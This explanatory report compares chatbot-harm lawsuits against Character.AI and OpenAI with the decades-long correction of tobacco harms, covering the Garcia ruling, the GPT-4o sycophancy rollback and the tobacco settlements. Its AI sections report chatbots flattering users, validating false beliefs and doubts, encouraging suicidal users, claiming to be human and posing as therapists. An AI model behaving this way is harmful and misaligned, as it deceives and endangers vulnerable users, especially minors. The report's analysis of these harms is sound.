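# Early chatbot-harm lawsuits as a test of how fast AI harms get corrected

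## How a harmful product gets corrected, and how the speed can be measured

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk with chatbots that play characters. She alleged that the app had caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, some of them targeting OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over suicides and mental-health crises that they blamed on its chatbot. Fortune (2025) reported that both companies deny the claims and say they have added parental controls in response. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits, which state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, announced on a single day in October 2026.

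These cases are early evidence of how long it takes to stop the harm when AI companies ship products that hurt their users. With tobacco, the usual comparison, it took decades. The timing matters to the broader debate about AI risk because much of the disagreement is about speed. Some people expect society to notice harms as they appear and fix them one by one, while others expect at least some harms to spread too fast, or stay hidden too long, to be fixed in time.

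OpenAI took a modest version of the first view after it had to withdraw a faulty ChatGPT update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it conceded that its tests would not catch everything and argued that real-world use helps it find subtler problems. Under that approach, users are the first to encounter the faults that tests miss, so much depends on how quickly the company reacts.

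### The steps from harm to remedy

A correction is a change in a product, a rule or a company's conduct whose purpose is to stop a known harm. Between the harm and the remedy lie several events that an observer can date:

1. **First injury.** The product hurts someone. Often nobody recognises this until later.
2. **Public evidence of a link.** A news report, a study or an official finding ties injuries to the product.
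3. **First lawsuit.**
4. **First product change** that the company makes to stop the harm.
5. **First law** that addresses the harm.
6. **First payment or verdict.** The company settles for money, or a court decides against it.
7. **Measured fall in harm.** Data show that the product now injures fewer people.

The order of the steps varies, and some may never happen. A regulator may act before anyone sues, and a company may change its product years before a legislature votes.

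Correction time is the time between two of these dated steps, so a figure for it is meaningful only when both steps are specified. OpenAI's faulty update shows how much the choice matters. The company finished releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The correction time from full release to first product change was two days. But the model had been on the market since May 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o "for a while". Measured from the model's launch, the correction time to the same product change was almost a year.

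The Florida case gives a much longer figure, but for a different pair of steps, the death and the first major court ruling. Setzer died on 28 February 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first major ruling in his mother's suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), on 21 May 2025, almost fifteen months later. It decided only that most of the suit could go ahead.

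A company will want to measure the speed of correction from the complaint to the product change, while a bereaved family has reason to measure it from the first injury to the day the injuries stop. Only the last step on the list marks the end of the harm. It is also the hardest to date, because companies announce new safety features, but someone has to look for a fall in injuries.

### Why a chatbot flatters

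Many of the complaints center on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the resulting answer is false or harmful. The usual explanation starts with how companies train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of writing. It then learns from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In a third stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

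If the people comparing answers like to be told they are right, the reward model will learn that preference. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, modelled how preference training changes a chatbot's answers. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If, in an invented example, every answer that endorses a user's false belief earns one point more than every answer that corrects it, and β is 1, the odds of endorsement rise by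 a factor of e, about 2.7. A model that endorsed the belief half the time would then do so 73% of the time, while one that endorsed it 1% of the time would stay under 3%. In this account, preference training amplifies a leaning the model already has and has little effect on a model that rarely endorsed the belief before. In their experiments, reward gaps of this kind were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up tried.

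OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update fits this fairly well. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But a small trial group of users liked it, and OpenAI, which had no pre-release test for sycophancy, released the update.

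There is good evidence that this explanation is incomplete. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These are small open models, and the finding does not contradict OpenAI's account of one update. But it does shift some of the responsibility to developers. If sycophancy comes largely from the text and example answers they select, it is harder to attribute to users' tastes and easier to describe as a design choice.

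Customers tend not to complain about sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. They then ran experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more candid chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends, yet participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again. The study does not test whether chatbots cause deaths, but it suggests that companies will be under little pressure from dissatisfied customers to correct sycophancy. That pressure would have to come largely from outside the market.

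The worry is greatest for companion chatbots, which companies build to play a friend, partner or character in long personal conversations. According to Garcia's complaint, the characters on Character.AI stammer, show the moving dots of someone typing, and often insist, when asked, that they are real people. ChatGPT is a general assistant, but in practice its uses overlap with those of companion chatbots. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun using it for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier.

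### How an injury suit runs in the United States

A civil suit begins when the injured person or their family, the plaintiff, files a complaint that describes the injury and how the defendant allegedly caused it, and asks for money or a court order to stop the conduct. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the suit should fail even if everything in the complaint is true. The judge therefore takes the factual allegations as true when ruling on the motion, so a plaintiff who survives it has not yet proved anything. The case then moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Many cases then settle, and the rest go to trial. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that the plaintiff must persuade the jury that the defendant is more likely than not responsible. Criminal cases require much stronger proof.

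Most of the chatbot suits rest on product liability, the law that holds sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Plaintiffs mainly make two kinds of claim. The first is that the product has a design defect, meaning a flaw in its design rather than in how one unit was made. Garcia alleged several, including that Character.AI did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. The second is failure to warn, meaning the seller did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge let that claim proceed too.

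All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Product liability law developed around things like cars and water heaters, and courts have generally refused to apply it to words and ideas. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

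Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a law-blog post on the ruling, called this distinction nonsensical. He argued that nobody can describe what is wrong with the app without describing its output, and that the design is part of the developer's expression. The objection has some force for a feature like human mannerisms, which consists of words, but it seems weaker for a missing age check. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). A court that accepted this label could end the product claims against the company.

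The plaintiff also has to show that the product caused the injury, and suicide rarely has a single cause. According to Garcia's complaint, a therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed her son with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. A defendant can offer the diagnosis as another explanation, to which the plaintiff can answer that his decline began, as Garcia alleges, after he downloaded the app. A ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't settle that kind of dispute.

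### The two usual shields

Technology companies sued over online content have long relied on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The law covers a service only for information that someone else provided. Many courts ask whether the company "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful, and if it did, the company loses that protection.

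The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treated it as an open question whether a chatbot's replies count as someone else's information. The model composes sentences that no other person wrote, so the company looks like their author. But it also works from other people's text and a user's prompt, somewhat like a search engine's autocomplete, which two federal trial courts had held to be protected. By May 2026, the National Law Review considered the Section 230 defence highly unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now target design features.

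In the Florida case, the defendants first argued that the chatbot's output is speech and that users have a right to receive it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that words strung together by a language model are speech. Goldman considered this plainly wrong, because speech is words strung together, and expected a strong appeal.

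Appeals on questions like these could take years, which would lengthen the time from lawsuit to verdict. They don't necessarily lengthen the time from lawsuit to product change, because a company that fears losing can change its product before the case ends.

### Warnings before the first lawsuit

Public evidence of a possible link was available well before Garcia sued. Replika, launched in 2017, offers users a customised avatar that can act as a friend, partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, after a series of press reports about risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, according to JD Supra. The app was aimed at adults but had no effective age check. It asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.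 The regulator acted under data-protection law and later fined Luka.

The following month, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father of two in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of increasingly intense conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on an app made by Chai Research. He had turned to it because he was anxious about the climate. The Markup (2023) reported that chat logs reviewed by the newspaper showed the chatbot encouraging him when he raised suicidal thoughts. His widow said she believed he would still be alive without Eliza. Logs read by one newspaper support her belief, but the man's anxiety came before the chatbot. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation nonetheless called the case a grave precedent, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

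Chai responded within weeks. *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband's Suicide* reported that William Beauchamp, one of Chai's founders, said the app would now show a helpful text beneath unsafe conversations. The time from public evidence to first product change was very short, but this measure doesn't show whether later users were any safer. The change also covered only one app, just as the Italian order covered only one company. According to his mother's complaint, Setzer downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023, less than three weeks after *La Libre* published its story.

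## Tobacco: from the first cancer studies to the 1998 settlement

Chai changed its app within weeks of a newspaper story. Researchers published strong evidence that cigarettes were harmful in 1950, but Congress did not pass the first federal law on the subject until 1965, and no smoker collected damages from a tobacco company until 2001.

The injuries had begun well before 1950. Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, and there were large increases in several other countries too. Some doctors put the rise down to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, tarred roads or cigarettes. The cause was hard to identify because lung cancer typically appears decades after a smoker's first cigarette. Most men also smoked, so a man with lung cancer who smoked did not stand out.

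German researchers were among the first to compare cancer patients' smoking histories with those of people without cancer. In a 1939 study, only 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men of similar ages. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* notes that English-language researchers rarely cited this study or a similar one from 1943 until much later, partly because of the war.

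### The 1950 studies

Five studies linking smoking to lung cancer in men appeared within nine months in 1950, according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*. All were case-control studies, which compare the pasts of people who have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people who don't (the controls). This design suits diseases that develop slowly, because researchers don't have to wait decades for healthy people to fall ill. But it relies on patients' memories, and a badly chosen control group can produce a false result.

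Ernest Wynder, who began his interviews as a medical student, ran the larger American study with Evarts Graham, a distinguished chest surgeon and heavy smoker. Among 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Wynder and Graham estimated that 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar ages were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked that heavily.

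*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients at 20 London hospitals with 709 patients who did not have cancer. Each pair was matched by sex and age group, and usually by hospital. Interviewers asked the patients about their smoking, and anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never been smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. Among the male smokers, 26.0% of those with lung cancer had most recently smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without cancer.

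A case-control study can compare odds, but it can't measure a smoker's risk directly because the researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to include. In the British study, the odds that a man had smoked were 647 to 2 if he had lung cancer and 622 to 27 if he didn't. The ratio of these odds is about 14. For a rare disease, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times as likely a smoker is as a nonsmoker to develop the disease. Statisticians had not yet worked out this method in 1950. Thun writes that with it, the British study would have reported a relative risk of 14 and the American one nearly 7, both too high to dismiss as bias.

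Doll and Hill checked whether their interviewers had biased the results by pressing cancer patients harder about smoking. The interviewers had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had affected the answers, these people should have looked like heavy smokers, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer.

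The two men also considered whether the association could exist without smoking causing the cancer. Cancer could not have led people to smoke, since the smoking came first. They also could not think of a common cause that would lead people to smoke and then, 20 to 50 years later, give them lung cancer. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing lung cancer.

### Why the studies did not settle the matter

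Many doctors and scientists did not accept this conclusion. Most of them smoked, as Thun points out, and the method was unfamiliar. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over an early case-control paper until Wynder and Graham's larger study arrived with Graham's name on it. Doctors generally gave little weight to statistical evidence. According to *Medicine and the Public*, the British pathologist Ernest Kennaway had pointed to cigarettes in work published in 1947, but it had little influence because it rested on correlations.

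Some of the doubt was reasonable. The statistician Ronald Fisher later argued that genes might incline the same people to both smoking and lung cancer. Doll and Hill had been unable to think of a common cause like this, and case-control studies alone could not rule it out.

Researchers responded with cohort studies, which record the habits of healthy people and then follow them to see who falls ill. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes the evidence available by 1964. All but two of 25 case-control studies had found a statistically significant link, and in seven cohort studies smokers' death rate from lung cancer was, overall, 10.8 times that of non-smokers. Wynder and Graham also painted tobacco tar on the skin of mice, and about half of the animals developed tumours. It took roughly a decade for the evidence to become very hard to dispute, and an honest industry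 might have waited for some of that evidence.

### The industry's response

In response to the mouse experiments, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York in late 1953. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* says the meeting led to the joint body of that name, which Hill & Knowlton ran from one floor below its own offices.

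On 4 January 1954, the companies published the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as an advertisement in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million Americans. It said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. The companies said they believed their products were not harmful to health. They also accepted responsibility for people's health, which they placed above every other business consideration, and promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health".

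Little of the research that followed addressed the question. The first chairman of the committee's scientific board testified in a 1960 trial that it had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved smoke carcinogenic. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

Tobacco companies' own scientists took the danger more seriously than the companies did in public. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Another Reynolds chemist wrote in 1956 that the company needed a way to remove potentially cancer-causing compounds from smoke. The industry kept disputing the evidence publicly for decades. Philip Morris's chairman told a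 television interviewer in 1971 that the company did not believe cigarettes were hazardous, and tobacco executives told Congress much the same in 1994.

This strategy only required the companies to maintain doubt about whether smoking was harmful, not to prove that it was safe. That doubt gave smokers a reason to continue and juries and legislators a reason to wait.

Tobacco companies first changed their product within a few years of the 1950 studies, so by that measure tobacco's correction time was short. During the 1950s and 1960s they promoted filters and then low-tar cigarettes, which customers took to be safer. But smokers were no safer, because milder smoke is easier to inhale deeply, and this cancelled any benefit the changes might have brought.

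### An official verdict and a weak label

By 1957 the U.S. Public Health Service had accepted that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, but this had little effect on policy. In 1961 four private health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission, and the following year Luther Terry, the Surgeon General (the government's chief spokesman on public health), agreed to appoint a committee. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, Terry took care to make the committee hard to attack. He let the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, nominate members along with others, and chose ten people who had never taken a public position on tobacco. The committee spent more than a year reviewing over 7,000 articles.

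Terry published the committee's report on a Saturday, 11 January 1964, partly to limit its effect on the stock market. The committee concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer in men and a probable cause in women, according to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. Average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers had at least twenty times the risk. The committee was more cautious about nicotine, calling smoking a habituation rather than an addiction. No Surgeon General's report firmly called nicotine addictive until 1988, and for years this delay made it easier to argue that smokers could stop whenever they chose.

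The share of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968, according to Gallup surveys cited by the National Library of Medicine.

Within months of the report, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to state that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases. Congress asked it to delay the rule, and in July 1965 passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act instead. The act required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" from January 1966. It did not require a warning in advertisements, and it barred federal and state authorities from requiring one.

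*Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention* reports that the original proposals for warning labels named cancer, heart disease and death, and that tobacco companies used political pressure to remove those terms. The companies also lobbied successfully to stop state and local governments from passing their own warning laws.

A second law, the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, changed the warning on cigarette packs from "may be hazardous" to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. The last commercials ran on 1 January 1971. The act also barred state law from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes. Most American injury claims arise under state law, so this clause later gave the companies a powerful defence in court.

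### The first lawsuits, from 1954

Lawyers usually divide the litigation into three waves. The first began in 1954, when an American smoker filed an injury suit. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the industry boasted for more than 40 years that it had never lost a case.

Early plaintiffs had to show that cigarettes caused their cancer while medical opinion was still divided. Even when they succeeded, courts were reluctant to hold a company responsible for a danger it could not have known about. Edwin Green, a Miami smoker with lung cancer, sued the American Tobacco Company in 1957 and died the next year. In 1960 a jury found that smoking Lucky Strikes had caused his death, but that the company could not have foreseen the danger by 1956, when doctors diagnosed his cancer. Florida's highest court later ruled that foresight was irrelevant to his type of claim, but a second jury sided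 with the company.

Green's lawyers could cite only published research. Teague's 1953 review was in a competitor's files, and plaintiffs would not see papers like it for decades. The companies benefited from the scientific uncertainty they were helping to maintain, because it made them appear to have known less.

### Cipollone and the second wave

By the 1980s the companies could no longer plausibly say the danger was unknown. In court, they argued instead that smokers had known about it and smoked anyway, and the warning label Congress had required since 1966 was good evidence for them. Outside court, the industry still maintained that nobody had proved smoking harmful.

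Rose Cipollone of New Jersey started smoking in 1942. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers on 1 August 1983, and she died of lung cancer the following year. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) recounts that, before any trial, the two sides fought over whether the labelling laws protected the companies. The trial judge ruled that they didn't, but an appeals court ruled in 1986 that they blocked claims about warnings and advertising from after the first law took effect.

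The trial took four months. In 1988 the jury found that one company, Liggett, had failed to warn smokers before 1966 and had broken promises of safety in its advertising, but it rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. It also decided that Cipollone had "voluntarily and unreasonably" taken on a known danger and assigned her 80% of the responsibility for her injuries, so her estate received nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for his own losses from the broken promises. This was the first verdict for damages against a cigarette maker in a smoker's case, but he never received the money. The appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues. By then her husband had also died, and their son continued the case.

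In June 1992, a divided Supreme Court held that the 1965 labelling law blocked no suits for damages. The controlling opinion read the 1969 amendment more broadly, as barring claims that a company should have put more or clearer warnings in its advertising or promotion after 1969. Claims that a company had lied, conspired to hide the facts or broken an express promise could continue. The first national law to address the harm, as amended in 1969, therefore partly shielded the companies that caused it.

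The ruling allowed the family to continue their case, but they dropped it later that year, after nine years and with a second trial still ahead. The industry had planned to exhaust plaintiffs in this way. It refused to settle, contested every point and appealed when it lost. Few plaintiffs' lawyers could match its spending, because they were paid only if they won. In 1988 a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote to colleagues that the company had won a group of cases by making the other side spend all of its money.

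### Leaked documents and the state suits

In 1994, thousands of pages of internal papers from Brown & Williamson reached journalists, members of Congress and a professor in San Francisco. Merrell Williams, a former paralegal, had copied them while working for a law firm that represented the company. The papers showed that people inside the company had privately discussed the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine decades earlier. Plaintiffs could now show jurors what the company had known, which plaintiffs in the first wave of lawsuits had been unable to do.

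In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the industry to recover what the state had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Because the state was suing over its own spending, the companies could not easily argue that the plaintiff had chosen the risk, as they could against a smoker. The claim covered thousands of patients, which made the sums large enough to justify a long lawsuit, and the state could share the work with other states and private law firms.

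Minnesota sued later in 1994, and its case forced millions of pages of internal documents into the public domain. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* says these became important evidence in later suits. In 1997 and 1998, Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately with the industry.

The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies on 23 November 1998. The companies promised to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, and to keep paying after that. They accepted limits on marketing, closed the Tobacco Institute and paid for a new anti-smoking organisation. The states gave up their claims for smoking-related health costs. They were free to spend the money as they liked, and many spent it on things other than tobacco control.

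The 1998 settlement came 44 years after the first lawsuit but only four and a half years after Mississippi's. Much of the delay came from the decades when plaintiffs sued one at a time, without the companies' documents. Once states with large claims had the documents and the money to keep litigating, the industry paid fairly quickly.

### Payments to smokers, and federal action

The settlement paid states rather than smokers. Grady Carter, a Florida man with lung cancer, was the first individual smoker to collect damages from the industry. He won a $750,000 verdict against Brown & Williamson in 1996. An appeals court overturned it, but the state's supreme court restored it, and the company paid him about $1.1 million including interest in 2001, 47 years after the first suit against the industry.

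Juries later awarded far more. In 2002 a Los Angeles jury ordered Philip Morris to pay the smoker Betty Bullock $28 billion in punitive damages, which courts impose to punish a defendant. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the jury estimated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease ever sues, and it multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000. The judge soon cut the sum to $28 million, but the jury had identified a real weakness in relying on individual lawsuits. If almost nobody sues, even a company that loses every case will pay for only a tiny part of the harm.

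The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She ordered them to publish corrective statements on subjects including addiction, second-hand smoke and the supposed benefits of low-tar cigarettes. After years of appeals, the first statements appeared as television and newspaper advertisements in November 2017, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports. The correction came eleven years after the ruling and almost 64 years after the *Frank Statement*.

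Regulation of cigarettes themselves also came late. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over them in 1996, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority. Congress did so in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. Under the act, the FDA can set standards for what cigarettes contain and restrict how companies sell them, but it cannot ban cigarettes outright.

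### The fall in smoking

The share of American adults who smoke has fallen from 42.4% in 1965 to 9.1% in 2025, according to preliminary federal survey figures cited in *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (Richardson, 2026). *Cigarette Smoking and Electronic Cigarette Use*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the same figure for 2025. The survey counts people as smokers if they have smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and now smoke every day or some days.

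The effect on disease took longer to appear. Lung cancer death rates among American men did not peak until around 1990, some forty years after the case-control studies, because many of the men dying then had started smoking in the 1940s and 1950s. Harvard Health's *Surgeon General's 1964 report* cites an estimate that the decline in smoking had prevented 8 million deaths by 2014.

Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, attributes the decline in smoking to taxes, price rises, smoking bans, public education and changing attitudes to smoking in public. These causes overlap, so it is hard to estimate how much each contributed. The evidence on price is particularly good. Economists commonly find that a 10% increase cuts cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4%.

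Litigation probably helped reduce smoking by raising prices as well as by bringing documents to light. The companies raised prices by about 45 cents a pack when they signed the 1998 settlement. But the settlement can't account for most of the decline in smoking since 1965, because more than half of the fall, in percentage points, had happened by 1998, when about 24% of adults smoked. The rate fell by a little over half a point a year both before and after the settlement. In proportion to the number of people still smoking, the later decline was faster, so the settlement may have helped, along with higher taxes and the spread of smoke-free laws.

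Some of the recent decline in smoking may also reflect people switching to e-cigarettes. Arrazola, Husten and colleagues found in *Notes from the Field* that the number of adults who smoked only cigarettes fell by about 6.8 million between 2017 and 2023, while the number who used only e-cigarettes rose by about 7.2 million. E-cigarettes expose users to fewer toxic chemicals than burning tobacco does, so the two are not equally harmful, but fewer people have given up nicotine than have given up smoking.

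The public effort behind the decline is not secure either. Stobbe reports that the Trump administration eliminated the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health and its "Tips from Former Smokers" advertising campaign, which by one estimate had helped more than a million Americans quit.

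## Character.AI: from a teenager's death to a ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Megan Garcia less than fifteen months after she sued, whereas tobacco companies faced injury suits for 47 years before one of them paid a smoker. Between Garcia's suit and the agreement, Character.AI announced four sets of changes to its app, the last of which ended open-ended chat for users under 18.

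### What Garcia alleged

Most of what the public knows about Sewell Setzer's use of the app comes from his mother's complaint, which no jury ever tested. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the complaint in its May 2025 order. By her account, Setzer talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to many others, including one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and she alleged that in some the characters talked about suicide.

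She alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit the school basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. In an undated journal entry he wrote that he could not go a single day without one of the characters. His parents took his phone away on 23 February 2024 because of his behaviour and mental health. Five days later he found it and exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died.

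Garcia is a lawyer, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the suit for her in October 2024. Miller and Lennett (2024) describe a 126-page complaint in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*. It named Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

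Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) opens by alleging that AI developers deliberately give their systems human qualities to blur fiction and reality. She objected to the app's human mannerisms, its lack of age checks and reporting tools, and users' inability to screen out indecent content. She also objected that it often recommended characters posing as mental health professionals. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also blamed heightened sycophancy, a memory that stored a psychological profile of each child, and a design that encouraged long conversations.

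This theory helps a plaintiff because she doesn't have to show that any single message was unlawful. It also fits a harm that allegedly built up over ten months of conversation.

Garcia named Google as a defendant because of its long involvement with the founders. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked there on LaMDA, a language model that could hold open-ended conversations. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched its chatbot about a year later. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in May 2023. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders as part of a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to Character Technologies' model.

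Garcia alleged that the founders had set up Character.AI to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, and that their return to Google left the company a shell. Google answered that it had not made or distributed the app and was only an investor and service provider.

### The other families

In December 2024 two Texas families sued, alleging that a 17-year-old boy with autism had begun to harm himself after using the app, and that a character had expressed sympathy for children who kill parents who limit their screen time. They also alleged that the app had exposed a girl to sexualised conversations from the age of nine. The families wanted a judge to shut the platform down until the company dealt with the alleged dangers, according to CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*.

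Families in Colorado and New York also sued in September 2025. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, alleged that she told a character about her suicidal feelings and that the app neither ended the conversations nor directed her to help. A New York family alleged that their daughter attempted suicide after her mother cut off her access to the app.

Peralta died in November 2023, three months before Setzer, but her parents did not sue until almost two years later. Once her case became public, any measure of Character.AI's correction time from the first known death had to start three months earlier.

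Character.AI denied the families' claims. Eric Goldman's blog had predicted in May 2025 that Garcia's early success would lead lawyers to bring more cases, and the September suits fit that prediction. But the Social Media Victims Law Center was already looking for such cases and might have filed them anyway.

### The ruling of May 2025

Character.AI's main argument for dismissal was that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI, a think tank, the company cited a long line of cases in which courts had thrown out claims that media companies' speech caused harm, including a minor's suicide. The Free Speech Center reported that the developers' lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

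Courts had refused to treat the content of video games and Dungeons & Dragons books as products, even when families blamed that content for deaths. In her order, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida got around these precedents by distinguishing the app from the words in it. She relied partly on a 2022 Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas it conveyed.

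Conway also cited a suit against the dating app Grindr over design choices, including its lack of age detection. Neither precedent was strong, because the first came from a state trial court and the second was a recommendation that no judge had adopted before the parties ended the case. Conway acknowledged that courts were split on whether social media platforms are products.

The defendants compared the chatbots to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that they needed to explain how chatbots resemble those media and had not done so. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot.

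Conway then turned to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about platforms that remove users' posts. Barrett had asked whether a human is still making an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave the decision to a language model. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this example than to an algorithm that carries out its owner's views, at least "at this stage of the litigation".

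The comparison with video games seems stronger than Conway allowed, since Character.AI's conversations also consist of characters and dialogue. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. But she left the question open, and the defendants could have raised it again with more evidence. FIRE also points out that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The company therefore faced possible discovery before a higher court considered its main defence.

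Conway kept Google in the case on two grounds. The first treated Google as the maker of a component, since Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google" and that it could not have run without Google's computing. The second was that Google had allegedly knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. This claim required actual knowledge, which Conway found plausible because Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter in 2023, but Twitter offered the same service to everyone, while Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

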